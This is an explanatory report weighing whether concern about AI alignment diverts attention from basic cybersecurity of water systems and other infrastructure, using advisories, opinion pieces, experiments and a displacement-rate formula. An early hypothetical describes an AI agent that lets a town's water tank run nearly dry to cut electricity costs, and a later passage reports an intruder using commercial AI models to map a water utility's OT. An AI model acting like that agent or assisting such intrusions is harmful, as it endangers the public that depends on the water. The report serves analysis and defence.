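# Does concern about AI alignment divert attention from the basic cybersecurity of critical infrastructure?

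## The claim and the systems it concerns

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Much of the public interest in alignment comes from worry about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, societal collapse or a permanent loss of human control. Critical infrastructure means the systems a society depends on, such as power, water, fuel, transport and hospitals. Small industrial computers run much of it, and many of them lack basic security, meaning known protections such as changed default passwords, device inventories, separate networks, restricted remote access and backups.

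Some critics claim that concern about AI alignment reduces the attention or resources that go to the basic cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. This report calls that the diversion claim. People who say something like this often mean quite different things, and several of them are not talking about alignment at all.

### A pumping station

A small town's pumping station might fill a water tank on a hill, from which gravity carries the water to the town. Engineers class equipment like this as operational technology (OT). The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, uses the term for programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do.

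A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, switches the pump on and off. *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026) compares the PLC to a household thermostat. A sensor measures the water level in the tank and sends the reading to the PLC. The PLC compares the reading with set points, which are values an engineer has entered, and starts or stops the pump's motor accordingly. For example, it might start the pump when the level falls below two metres and stop it at four. This process runs all night unattended and uses no AI.

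The operator works some miles away at a screen, which engineers call a human-machine interface. It displays the tank level, and she can use it to change the set points or start the pump by hand. Her command travels like this:

operator's screen → control server → communications link → PLC → pump

The public connection usually enters at the communications link. The link may be a private wire or a radio channel, but it may also be a cellular or internet connection. NIST notes that remote sites often have a second way in, a separate connection that lets staff diagnose and repair equipment from a distance. If either one gives the PLC an address that anyone on the public internet can reach, the PLC is internet-exposed, and it counts as exposed whether or not it has a password. An intruder who comes in here skips the operator's screen and the control server altogether. Once past the login, if there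 is one, he can enter new set points that leave the tank nearly empty, and the PLC will run them exactly as it ran the old ones. (There is also a roundabout route, through the utility's office computers to the control server, which is why NIST wants the office and OT networks kept apart.)

CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023) gives short, basic advice. The US cybersecurity agency published it after intruders reached a programmable logic controller (PLC) at an American water facility. It advises operators to change the default password, which was "1111" on that model, and to take the PLC off the open internet, or put a firewall and a VPN in front of it if they need remote access. It also recommends requiring a second proof of identity for remote logins and keeping a backup of the controller's program.

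None of this requires new research. The station lacks a few hours of someone's time, the money for a contractor, or a regulator who insists on the work. If concern about alignment diverts anything from this pump, it diverts that kind of labor, funding or regulatory attention.

### Alignment and its neighbours

Suppose the town now hands the pumping schedule to an AI agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, and asks it to cut the electricity bill. The agent lets the tank run almost dry every night, because pumping costs money and nobody told it to keep water for the fire brigade. This is a simple alignment failure, because the agent followed the words of the instruction but missed what the people meant.

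Plenty else can go wrong with AI near a pump, and commentators tend to file all of it under "AI safety".

One is AI adoption, meaning the decision to install an AI system and how competently somebody installs it. CybersecAsia quotes a consultancy's February 2026 prediction that "misconfigured AI" will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. The consultancy made the prediction in a press release without fully explaining its method. The accompanying commentary attributed such failures to errors like a flawed update script or "a misplaced decimal point", which would do the same damage in a controller with no AI in it.

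AI-assisted hacking is a different case, in which a person wants to break in and uses AI to do it faster. SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* reports that five US agencies warned of such attacks on Siemens PLCs in August 2026. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes an intruder who used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, but failed to get into its OT. This case is hard to separate from alignment, because the models did what their user wanted but presumably not what their developers wanted, and getting a model to refuse such requests is partly alignment work. But Dragos, the security firm that investigated, gave utilities familiar advice, which was to separate their networks, strengthen their logins and monitor their traffic.

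AI security, another kind of security, protects models and the companies that build them from theft and tampering. In a speech, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2023) called security "an essential pre-requisite" for AI that is safe and reliable. This is easy to mistake for infrastructure security. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent warns that misaligned AI could mount sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and asks for "basic internal security at labs". That would protect the AI company's network without changing the password at a pumping station.

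Inconsistent use of the term "AI safety" adds to the confusion. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) notes that the term is sometimes used for the alignment camp as a whole. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) complain that AI developers have conflated "safety" with alignment, stripping the word of the precise meaning it had for decades among engineers of dangerous machinery. A critic who calls AI safety a distraction could therefore mean any of these things, and evidence about one of them does not necessarily apply to alignment.

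### Three versions of the diversion claim

1. Alignment takes public attention. Reporters, voters and politicians who are busy with rogue AI think less about water pumps.
2. Alignment takes money, staff or lawmaking time. An agency hires an AI specialist instead of a water-security inspector, say, or a committee spends its session on AI bills.
3. Alignment leads operators to connect systems they would have kept isolated.

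These are separate claims. Attention can shift without any change in spending, and a single official can shift a budget without any press coverage. Unlike the others, the third version needs an intermediate step, since it is far from obvious why fear of AI would lead anyone to connect a pump to the internet. The most likely step is that talk of enormous danger also makes AI sound enormously powerful, so operators hurry to install it and open up their networks to do so.

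### Who makes the claim

The latest statements come from opinion writers. In June 2026 Jennifer Sensiba complained, in CleanTechnica's *The Real AI Safety Discussion That Just Isn’t Happening*, that AI labs "focus almost entirely on prevention". She wrote that they try to align the model so that it never makes a catastrophic mistake, and leave out the emergency managers who plan for when prevention fails. She cites past disasters such as the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, in which a software bug in an alarm system and overgrown trees left 50 million people without power. This is a sensible argument for involving emergency managers. But she is describing a gap in the labs' planning for a future in which AI helps run the grid, and she does not say that any utility has less money or fewer staff because of alignment work.

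John Mac Ghlionn's *Now that everything is computer, it only takes one disgruntled employee* (The Blaze, November 2026) comes closer to the first version. He grants that worry about AI is warranted, but says that focusing on it "risks distracting leaders" from saboteurs inside the organisations that run infrastructure. He relies on a paper from Michigan Technological University that models how an industrial control system moves between healthy, impaired and attacked states, and that finds insiders more likely to succeed than outsiders. Even if the model is right, it has no bearing on whether politicians neglect insiders *because* they are thinking about AI. For that half of the argument, he offers only the remark that senators like Bernie Sanders "fixate" on AI. Both articles are therefore useful as examples of the claim, but not as evidence that concern about AI diverts attention.

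Academics made a more careful case in 2023, after the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote that such a priority "necessarily implies that we will divert attention and resources" from present concerns, including cybersecurity. They counted lawmaking time among those resources, since governments pass only so many laws a year. That is surely true, but "necessarily" is too strong, because a new priority can bring in new money or take money from something other than security. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) were more guarded and did not discuss infrastructure security. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, they wrote that a focus on rogue AI "might exacerbate the more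 likely risks", chiefly by giving more power to the companies that ask for regulation.

The claim's strongest proponent from the security world is probably Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He attended the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023 and thought it a success, but in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* he worried about "the balance of finite effort". "Hype hurts security," he argued, recalling that governments had warned of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" a decade or two earlier. By his account, effort went to a threat that turned out to be close to non-existent, and the ordinary software flaws behind everyday data theft and disruption got less attention.

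Martin's experience gives this argument some weight, and Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) also faults the old rhetoric for distracting people from practical priorities. But the argument rests on an analogy, with no budget or staffing figures to support it. The imaginary catastrophe in the precedent was itself a cyberattack, so somebody who warns today that hackers could cut off a city's water sounds rather like the people Martin was criticising. His history therefore better supports putting dull repairs ahead of dramatic scenarios in general than putting infrastructure ahead of AI. Martin has since treated the question as open, asking in *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?* (2025) whether AI will upset the balance that has so far kept the predicted catastrophes away.

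The same reasoning has been applied to water systems. In 2026 Jimmy Wylie, a malware analyst at Dragos, examined apparently AI-written malware aimed at Israeli desalination plants and found that it did not work. He wrote in Dragos' *ZionSiphon* that people who defend water systems "have finite time and attention", and that whatever they spend on malware that doesn't work they cannot spend on groups with a record of real intrusions. CyberScoop's news report on the post, *Dragos*, has him saying that the publicity had "likely diverted" resources from the water sector's real threats, which is a stronger claim than the post makes. Both claims are about AI-assisted hacking and come from a company that sells security for operational technology (OT). They lend some support to the idea that defenders' attention is scarce, but none to the idea that alignment uses it up.

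Criticism also comes from within AI risk research. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) faults AI safety researchers for "vague" accounts of losing control to a future superintelligence, and for underrating what AI cyber weapons could soon do to infrastructure. This disagreement is over which AI threat deserves attention and does not extend to basic security failures such as default passwords.

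Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, come closest to defending the third version. They argue that "AI safety" advocates, invoking an arms race with China and speculative existential risks, are working to "accelerate the adoption of AI within defense and critical infrastructure" with weaker safeguards than engineers would normally accept. This supplies the missing step from fear to hasty adoption. However, their main subject is military AI, and they describe technologists and governments lowering safety standards. Nobody seems to have documented an operator who connected a controller to the internet because of concern about alignment.

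### Two replies

The first reply is that the investments are separate. An AI company pays a researcher to study how models form goals, a town pays a technician to look after its pumps, and cancelling the first job does not fund the second. Martin partly supports this reply when he calls the various AI risks "largely separate challenges" that need different work. The organisation of American water supply also supports it. In Federal News Network's *Our drinking water systems are more connected than ever* (2026), Dave Hinchman of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, counts some 170,000 owner-operators of water and water-treatment facilities. Most federal guidance to them is not mandatory, so most decisions about passwords and modems are local and have little to do with debates over superintelligence. The reply is weaker for national legislatures and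 cybersecurity agencies, where the same people may have to handle both subjects.

The second reply is that the two concerns support each other. Some of the people most worried about AI also ask for better infrastructure security. In *Cybersecurity and AI*, the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, calls for ways to apply security best practices systematically and warns that AI could make a devastating attack on infrastructure much easier. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, explains network segmentation and access controls in *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse*. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic joined cloud, telecoms and security companies in writing a public letter that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" and urging organisations to use it to secure critical infrastructure, according to Axios'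 *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

This counts at least somewhat against the view that people concerned about AI alignment and people concerned about basic cybersecurity form rival camps. But the concern in these texts is mostly AI-assisted hacking, which even a perfectly aligned model might still make easier if misused, and a letter does not itself fix basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. The second reply needs evidence of an effect just as much as the diversion claim does.

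### Why neglect alongside alarm proves little

The neglect of infrastructure cybersecurity predates mainstream concern about AI extinction risk by about twenty years. GAO has reported on cyber threats to infrastructure since 2003, according to Hinchman, while Lazar and colleagues date the arrival of AI extinction risk in mainstream debate to 2023. This order of events makes it hard to blame growing interest in alignment for the fact that water controllers are still connected to the internet with weak passwords.

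Cybersecurity Dive attributes weak infrastructure security to overworked staff, small budgets, ageing equipment and a low tolerance for downtime. Small utilities typically have one to three technical employees who each cover several roles, according to a former White House cyber official in MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026). A utility like that would struggle to secure its PLCs even if there were no concern about AI alignment.

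Concern about alignment could still have made an old problem worse or slowed its improvement. Crowding out means a fall in one activity compared with what would otherwise have happened. Perhaps Congress would have passed a water-security law by now if AI had not taken up its time. Anyone making that claim would have to identify a bill, grant or job that was about to go to infrastructure security before it was diverted.

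Even if spending on infrastructure security were rising, concern about alignment could still be diverting attention from it. As AI improves, people have more reason to worry about alignment, and utilities have more reason to strengthen their security because intruders have better tools. That alone could make both kinds of work grow year after year, even if each was taking something from the other.

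## When one concern displaces another

Concern about alignment can crowd out basic security only if the two compete for something, such as legislators' or engineers' time. People have argued about this kind of competition for years, but mostly about whether fear of extinction distracts from AI's present harms, such as biased software and disinformation. Hardly anyone considered infrastructure such as water pumps, and the arguments apply to it only in part.

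### Finite attention

Richards and colleagues, who objected in 2023 to making extinction by AI a global priority, argue that displacement would happen because academics can study only so many risks and funders have to choose priorities. They use the example of asteroids, which could end our species if large enough. The world spends little on deflecting them because a major global effort would take resources from more likely problems such as climate change.

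People also "take cues from each other about what to attend to", so their attention converges on the same topics. Suppose a newspaper leads with rogue AI. A senator then expects questions about it, her staff arrange a hearing, and other newspapers cover the hearing. Everyone is behaving sensibly, and nobody has decided that water security matters less, but they are all now focused on rogue AI. VentureBeat reported that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru likened the constant talk of extinction to a cyberattack that floods a server with traffic until ordinary users cannot get in.

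Institutions may then write rules about whatever concerns them most at the time. Richards and colleagues imagine a compulsory questionnaire on how a researcher's work might add to existential risk, and worry that it would take attention from more mundane questions, such as whether the work is reproducible. The equivalent for utilities would be a government form with questions about runaway AI but none about modem security.

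Some displacement is almost certain because time is limited, but which activities lose time depends on how people make room. Suppose a committee gives 1% of its time to water security and then adds ten hours of hearings on AI. Water security loses about six minutes if the committee cuts all its other work proportionally, but it could lose all its time if the committee drops whatever seems dullest.

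Richards and colleagues also claim that prioritising existential risk may impair work on known risks, but that "the converse is not true." Finite attention can't explain this asymmetry, because attention given to either kind of risk is unavailable for the other. The asymmetry depends on their further claims that the severity of extinction distorts people's judgment and that work on present harms also helps against later ones. But if one kind of work can help the other, it is hard to see why the help should only run one way. They partly concede this, since they don't want research on existential risk to stop, they expect some of it to bring immediate benefits, and they accept that talk of rogue AI could draw policymakers to AI safety.

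They list cybersecurity among *current AI safety concerns*, so a pump controller with a default password and no AI in it falls outside their list. A critic who wanted to extend the argument to such equipment would have to identify people whose attention moved away from it. A committee calendar showing that a hearing on superintelligence replaced one on water security would be initial evidence.

### Comparisons that sound odd

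The blogger Scott Alexander had attacked the idea of a fixed pool two years earlier. In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* he criticised a Washington Post article by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Some readers defended Acemoglu by saying that the public has a limited amount of interest in AI, so whatever superintelligence uses up is no longer available for unemployment or autonomous weapons. Alexander replied the next day, in July 2021, with *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*

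He asked why nobody talks this way about other subjects, and offered six sentences of the form "instead of worrying about X, we should worry about Y":

- police brutality, and police faking evidence
- Republican obstruction in Congress, and new COVID variants in the Third World
- nuclear war, and smaller wars such as the one in Ethiopia
- pandemic preparedness, and ordinary diseases like pneumonia
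- drug companies' lobbying, and fossil fuel companies' lobbying
- racism against black Americans, and racism against Uighurs in China

All six sounded wrong to him, for different reasons. The two police problems reinforce each other, since anyone who hears about one is readier to believe the other. Congress and COVID have so little to do with each other that they barely compete for attention. The pairs about war and disease are closest to the AI argument because each sets a large speculative danger against a smaller, obvious one, but he still couldn't imagine anyone arguing that way.

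From this he built what he called a toy model, using terms from economics. Two concerns are complements if more of one makes people want more of the other, substitutes if it makes them want less, and neutral otherwise. Closely related topics are more likely to be complements or substitutes, but it is hard to tell in advance which. He wrote sarcastically that Acemoglu's defenders must think near-term and long-term AI risk are "the only two substitute goods in the entire intellectual universe".

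His explanation for this special treatment is that many commentators find long-term AI risk silly. Cutting it therefore looks free to them, and they don't feel they are attacking a worthy cause. (They also misjudge the donors, he thought, who would move their money to other existential risks.)

Häggström (2024), a mathematician whose own sympathies lie mostly with AI safety, makes a similar point more neutrally in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He considers two neighbouring fields, A and B, that together make up a larger field, C. If C has a fixed amount of attention and money, B loses whatever A gains. But interest in A may make people take all of C more seriously and so increase the total, and B gains too if enough of the increase reaches it. He says that whether B gains or loses overall is an empirical question.

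Whether concern about AI alignment displaces concern about infrastructure security depends largely on the setting. In a national newspaper, alignment and pump passwords are about as related as Congress and COVID. Alexander compares neutral concerns to vineyards and space programmes, which use some of the same labour but don't meaningfully compete. They would compete if that labour were scarce enough, as it may be in a small utility where one overworked person is responsible for both alignment and passwords.

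Alexander recalled an article proposing that money for curing disabilities go to social support for disabled people instead. He thought this was easy to explain, because a single funder could have a budget for disability and choose between the two. A utility with one budget for computer risks is in the same position. So Alexander's model gives little reason to expect displacement across society, but it readily allows for displacement inside an organisation. Anyone using the model to argue that concern about alignment doesn't divert attention from cybersecurity would have to show that utilities and security agencies treat the two concerns as mutually supportive, or pay for them separately.

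### The Olympics and disaster relief

Alexander's evidence is about what people say, and people may not mention real trade-offs. He himself suggests that advocates of different causes may have a "gentleman's agreement" not to attack each other. There is also better evidence than how a sentence sounds.

His essay includes a seventh comparison, between sports and fashion on one side and climate change on the other. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, found that the Olympic Games do take help away from victims of floods and other disasters, though hardly anyone makes that complaint either. They studied 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002, of which American television networks covered about a tenth and the US government's disaster office helped with about a fifth. The main networks' evening news lasted half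 an hour, so a big story pushed others out. A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percent less likely to make the news and 6 percent less likely to get American relief.

The timing of the Olympic Games is unrelated to how badly a flood hurts people, so this is good evidence that news coverage itself affects aid, rather than that severe disasters attract both. In one pair of cases, a storm in India that killed 250 people made the American news, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released aid. About a year later, a similar Indian storm killed 278 people on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no US government relief.

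Another result in the same study fits Alexander's argument. A disaster was about 7 percent *more* likely to get coverage if the networks had reported one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. The first report seems to have made the second more likely, though Eisensee and Strömberg note that a period of unusual interest in disasters might explain both.

Concerns other than the two AI risks can also substitute for each other. In *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues (2020) gave people information about the importance of charity and found that they donated more to charities and less to politics. Information about political campaigns had the opposite effect. Outside the laboratory, foreign natural disasters reduced political donations. Some donors behave as if they had been told, "Instead of worrying about the Senate race,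 worry about the earthquake," which resembles the statements Alexander lists as absurd.

One concern can therefore displace another even when comparing the two sounds odd, but this doesn't establish that concern about alignment displaces attention to cybersecurity. An ambassador could declare a disaster quickly when prompted by television coverage, whereas a utility that has put off changing a password for six years probably wasn't waiting for news coverage to prompt it. Attention to a problem can also fall without concern about it falling. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020) found that when COVID-19 arrived, attention to climate change and terrorism fell but worry about them did not.

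### Rival groups

Some people who worry about AI extinction have a more cynical explanation for why others call that worry a distraction. Supporting action against extinction risk means admitting that its loudest advocates were right. The advocates then gain status, their critics lose it, and audiences become more willing to trust the advocates' other opinions. Someone who thinks these advocates care too little about biased algorithms therefore has a reason to resist them, whether or not funding shifts from one problem to the other.

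This would explain why the police example sounds strange. Largely the same people complain about brutality and faked evidence, so attention to either complaint raises the standing of both. By contrast, "the war on drug cartels distracts from treating addiction" sounds natural, because in the United States supporters of those two policies tend to be political opponents.

Häggström gives some support to this reading. He expected AI ethicists and AI safety researchers to accuse each other equally, but found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from the ethicists. However, he is a participant in the dispute, and someone who believes that extinction risk is imaginary has reason to call it a distraction even without a rival. Critics motivated by jealousy could also be right about where the budget went.

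Concern about alignment would affect security at a pumping station only if alignment researchers gained influence at the expense of the engineers who secure industrial equipment. There is little sign of that, and the Center for AI Safety, for example, asks for better infrastructure security. Displacement is more plausible on a government advisory board with ten seats, where an alignment researcher might replace somebody who has run a water plant. A critic would need to show that this happened and that the board's advice on basic security got worse.

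### Taking the argument apart

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the distraction argument from newspaper articles, blogs and interviews. In this version, talk of existential risk has four effects, anything with those effects distracts from present harms, and so such talk distracts from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anybody.

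- *More hype and investment.* Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT explains both the money and the alarm more simply, and that more investment could pay for work on present and future problems alike.
- *Executives who dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves.* Executives are prominent, but academics and politicians also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In tobacco and energy, executives dominated debates while playing risks down.
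- *Companies that steer discussion towards the future.* They found limited evidence of this. Google's chief executive, for instance, responded to a present failure in 2024 by taking an image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures.
- *Politicians who write laws for future AI.* California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

The paper concludes that the claim is "largely unsupported" but allows that some trade-offs may exist. For example, someone worried about present harms might pay to remove bias from training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

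The most useful part of the study is its separate question about causation, since ChatGPT could easily have driven up two things that had no effect on each other. The claim of displacement may still be true even if it is unsupported. For example, the governor who signed deepfake bills might have signed more of them if nobody had ever discussed extinction. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, so at least one member of the team has a stake in the answer.

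None of the four effects involves utilities, but the three questions are easy to apply to them. Suppose a critic says that a security agency lost its water inspectors to work on AI. For this to have weakened basic security, the number of inspectors must have fallen, concern about alignment must have caused the fall rather than something like a hiring freeze, and utilities must then have done less basic security work. If any of these is false, concern about alignment did not reduce security work in this way, though it could have done so in others.

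### The displacement rate

"Distraction" can mean anything from a lost minute to a cancelled programme. The displacement rate, written *d*, puts a number on it:

$$d = -\frac{\Delta S}{\Delta A}$$

*A* is the amount of alignment work and *S* is the amount of basic security work, both measured in hours or both in money. The symbol Δ means the change from what would otherwise have happened. The minus sign makes *d* positive when security work falls as alignment work rises.

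A hypothetical utility has one security engineer, who works 40 hours a week. Her manager wants an AI agent to schedule the pumps and asks her to check that it won't run the tank dry. This new AI risk review takes 4 hours a week, so ΔA = 4. (Checking only whether the agent leaked customers' addresses wouldn't count as alignment work.) To make room, she drops 4 hours of patching (installing fixes for known software flaws). Then ΔS = −4 and *d* = −(−4)/4 = 1, meaning that each hour of alignment work has displaced an hour of security work.

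Her limited hours alone don't determine *d*. If she had skipped 4 hours of meetings instead, *d* would be 0. If the review led her to a remote connection that still had its default password, and she then spent an extra hour each week closing similar holes, her security work would fall by only 3 hours, so *d* would be 0.75.

If a donor pays for a separate alignment laboratory whose ten researchers work a combined 400 hours a week, and the utility changes nothing, then ΔA is 400, ΔS is 0, and *d* is 0.

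The rate can also be negative. Suppose the AI review alarms the utility's board, which finds new money for a contractor to spend 10 hours a week separating networks and changing passwords. The engineer still loses her 4 hours of patching, but security work rises by a net 6 hours. With 4 hours of alignment work, *d* = −6/4 = −1.5, and the two concerns are complements. But if the board was afraid of hackers who use AI, and not of losing control of its own agent, the contractor's hours aren't evidence about the effect of concern about alignment.

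ΔS is hard to measure because nobody can see how many hours the engineer would have spent patching without the AI review. If she patches for 20 hours a week one year and 22 the next, but would have reached 26 without the review, ΔS is −4 even though her hours rose.

A low *d* doesn't guarantee safety either. The formula gives an hour spent on an office printer the same weight as an hour spent taking a controller off the internet. It also leaves out the risk created when operators connect equipment because they are excited about AI, so *d* can be 0 even when a pump has become reachable over the internet.

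The displacement rate, *d*, can also depend on whether it is measured for a person, an organization or a country. A plant worker's week is fixed in the short run, so a new task has to replace another, but an agency can reassign staff, recruit, or ask for a bigger budget. Suppose an agency creates a full-time alignment post, gives it to a water inspector, and then hires a utility's security engineer to take over the inspections. The agency has lost no security work, so its *d* is 0. But if the utility can't replace its engineer, the country has gained 40 hours of alignment work and lost 40 hours of security work, so the national *d* is 1. The utility's own *d* is undefined because it did no alignment work and the formula would divide by zero.

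The national *d* can also be low when *d* at individual utilities is high. Suppose fifty utilities each move 4 hours a week from patching to alignment reviews, while new laboratories elsewhere add 1,800 hours a week of alignment research. Nationally, alignment work rises by 2,000 hours a week and security work falls by 200, so *d* is 0.1, although it is 1 at each of the fifty utilities.

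## Public and political attention

The simplest version of the diversion claim is that people who worry about rogue AI worry less about something else. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a related claim, that news about AI ending humanity makes people care less about harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

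### Five headlines

Three online experiments in 2024 had 10,800 participants in total, each of whom took part only once. All were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence, its present harms, or its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone or politics.

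Participants then rated extinction-type risks, present harms and benefits, mainly on whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, those who had just read about it should have rated those harms lower.

The extinction headlines did have an effect on their own subject. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. Without that, a lack of distraction might only mean that nobody had read the headlines properly. Their effects on ratings of *present* harms were as follows:

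| Question about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause them? | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Could AI cause them? | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Could AI cause them? | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
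| How significant would they be? | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How significant would they be? | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. The adjustment makes the test stricter because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and anyone who tests that many will find some apparent effects by chance.

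Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the February one is clearly more than chance. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. The June figures (an increase of 0.11 with an unadjusted P value of 0.45) imply a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. That rules out a fall as large as May's among the June participants, but not a small one. Differences between the two experiments might also matter. Half of the May participants were British, and each May participant rated only one statement about present harms, whereas the June participants rated all of them.

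Hoes and Gilardi say they "do not find consistent evidence" of distraction in these numbers. This is more cautious than their title and probably the right reading.

The experiment is still the best evidence available on individuals, because the experimenters decided which headlines each participant read. In ordinary life, people who follow news about AI extinction differ from everyone else in many ways, and events like the launch of ChatGPT raise several worries at once. In the experiment, the groups should have differed only in the headlines they read. Participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, including those who had just read about catastrophe. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the distraction argument, in which frightening headlines push everyday AI problems out of people's minds.

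Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic who co-wrote the 2023 warning that a focus on rogue AI might worsen risks that are more likely, welcomed the experiments and said he had been wrong about distraction. But he had changed his mind more than a year before they were published.

### What nobody asked the participants

The article's finding can't be assumed to apply to the cybersecurity of infrastructure. A default password on a pump controller is not an AI harm, and the article mentions no question about cybersecurity or infrastructure. The closest of its 19 outcomes is the "importance of other societal issues", which could have included the water supply, but the article doesn't list the issues or give the result. Someone who has just read that AI is dangerous has an obvious reason to take biased AI more seriously too, but no such reason to think about a modem in a pumping station.

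Another limitation is that the diversion claim is about years of coverage, while the participants read five headlines and answered the questions in a single survey. Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up. The effect of the headlines might fade within hours, but a newspaper that runs such stories every week might gradually reduce its readers' interest in everything else.

Participants also didn't have to choose between risks, since a person using a rating scale can give ten points to both extinction and misinformation. Some participants in the first two experiments did rank items by their impact, but the article doesn't report the rankings, and judging which outcome would be worse is very different from deciding which one to fund. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically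 occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

Sisco and colleagues found a gap between worry and attention when COVID-19 arrived, and British data quantify it. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. On three of four measures, they thought climate change just as serious as before, and on the fourth the drop was tiny. But the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" had fallen by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%. Hoes and Gilardi measured something like perceived seriousness, whereas a senator who plans her week around what people are talking about would respond to the amount of discussion.

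The experiments also did not test people who run agencies. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of the habit of treating AI as human-like, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) say that the finding counts against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. They set it beside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible. Both the finding and this argument could be right, since a government's agenda can change without its citizens' opinions changing.

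### Looking for traces in 2023

In late 2023, an AI governance researcher who described himself as closer to the existential-risk side looked for evidence outside the laboratory that attention to AI extinction displaces other concerns. Interest in AI extinction had jumped that spring. GPT-4 came out on 14 March, an open letter calling for a pause in AI training followed a week later, and the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared on 30 May. He reasoned that if such attention comes at the expense of other concerns, the issue of current AI harms and the people who campaign on it should have suffered in the following months.

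He compared several indicators, and most of them pointed the other way.

- *Policy.* President Biden's executive order on AI, in October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bills on matters such as deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The British AI safety summit in November was an exception, as three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. He counted this as some evidence of crowding out, though the organisers had said that other bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation.
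- *Google searches.* He followed 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, copyright and well-known critics of AI companies. Interest in 11 of them was higher after the spring than between ChatGPT's launch and the spring.
- *Followers.* Several of those critics seemed to gain followers on Twitter faster than before.
- *Grants.* In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years. Its grant in 2021 had been $570,000 over five. In November, ten philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms.

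He called each of these weak on its own, and thought that together they gave "some reason" to doubt displacement.

None of this evidence shows what would have happened without the warnings about extinction. Searches for nearly all AI-related topics would probably have risen in 2023 after ChatGPT's launch even without those warnings, and they might have risen more. Grants can take months to approve, so a foundation that lost interest in June could still have been paying out money in August.

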